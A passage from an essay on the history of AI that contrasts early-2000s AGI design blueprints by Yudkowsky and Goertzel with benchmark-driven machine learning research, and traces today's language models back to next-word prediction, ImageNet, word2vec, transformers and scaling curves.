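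He said a theory of mind could be tested against evidence from psychology and neuroscience, or by trying to build a mind from it, which he called the "acid test". He chose to build, and planned to start when his institute found the money. Before anyone had built the design, he decided that it fell short of Jaynes's standard of precision and gave it up. He might have been right to, but neither the proposal nor the decision was based on any measurement.

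Machine learning researchers could fairly say that people fool themselves when they work only on paper. A paper design has no error rate, so its author can revise it for years without learning whether any of the changes help. The researchers' habit of testing on new data also protected them from results like Webmind's 90% accuracy on the Dow Jones.

In fairness to the blueprints, an error rate measures only the task that somebody chose to measure. In 1998 the best network and the best support vector machine had the same score on digits, and nothing in the score suggested that one of them would lead to machines that write programs and the other would not. A falling error rate on digits also gave no indication of how far away a mind was, or what else it would need. Somebody had to ask how memory, perception and reasoning fit together, and what would happen if a machine could change its own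 goals. The blueprints addressed these questions, which a researcher who had to beat 0.8% by the next conference deadline had little reason to consider. Banko and Brill's results also show that a whole field can measure carefully for years at the wrong scale of training data.

Both groups ranked neural networks low but agreed on little else about them. Around 2000, it was common to think that the period of neural networks was over. Researchers who preferred support vector machines did so because they made fewer errors or came with a proof, and could change their minds if the results changed. Most of Yudkowsky's objections did not depend on results, since a network that read every digit perfectly would have been just as opaque and, in his terms, just as far from a mind.

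Machine learning research and the blueprints did differ in their use of statistics. The field replaced neural networks with methods that were, if anything, more statistical, and Yudkowsky's draft had no role for those either. Goertzel was closer to the field. His company used standard learning methods in its products, and he soon moved his logic back towards probability, but he kept statistical methods peripheral to his designs.

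### Where present systems come from

The language models of 2025 and 2026 descend mainly from research that was out of fashion in 2000. Their training begins with the task that Bengio and colleagues gave their network, predicting the next word, and they still represent each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers learned by backpropagation. The lists are now longer, a transformer computes the prediction from them, and there is far more training text. A model trained on 14 trillion words uses a million times as many as Bengio and colleagues had in 2003.

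Image recognition linked the two. Cardon and colleagues describe data growing from the 9,298 digits that LeCun used at the end of the 1980s to ImageNet's 14 million labelled pictures. In 2009 researchers used graphics chips to train networks up to 70 times faster. A vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that at the 2012 ImageNet competition, a network from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory had an error rate of about 17%, compared with about 27% for the next three entries. He remembered that Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, asked LeCun whether the model was fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and that LeCun was delighted to say they were exactly the same. This was roughly true, since both were convolutional networks trained by backpropagation, but the new one was much bigger and used a different kind of unit and some new training tricks.

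A year later, a program called word2vec reduced the computation needed to learn lists of numbers that represent words, making them practical for everyone to use. Transformers followed in 2017. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the prediction error of language models falls along a smooth curve as the data, the network and the computing power grow. Banko and Brill had drawn a curve of the same general kind nineteen years earlier, for a much smaller problem. They had also found that a program can make itself worse by learning from its own output. Companies know about this result. They train models on text written by other models, but try to check it first, for example by running the code or testing the answer to a mathematical problem.

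Support vector machines had much less lasting influence. They worked best on small datasets and required too much computation on large ones. Random forests and related methods have lasted better, and banks and insurers still use them for data in tables. Pearl's diagrams became important in medicine and economics, where people need to know what a treatment or a policy will cause. Neither random forests nor Pearl's diagrams have much to do with how a chatbot works. Researchers tested all of these methods on data they had kept back from training, a practice that every AI company has inherited.

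Very little of the machinery in the blueprints reached present systems. But in a footnote to the 2002 draft, Yudkowsky suggested that a commercial project with many kinds of customers might instead start with a shallow design that loosely combined skills for different tasks, and that its research might then keep producing deeper and more specialised parts inside. This describes the development of language models fairly well, except that training produced most of the parts.

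The goal of general intelligence passed from the blueprints' designers to machine learning researchers partly through people such as Legg, who worked for Goertzel at Webmind before he helped found DeepMind in 2010. DeepMind also aimed to build a general intelligence, and it first became famous for a program that used a convolutional network to learn to play arcade games.
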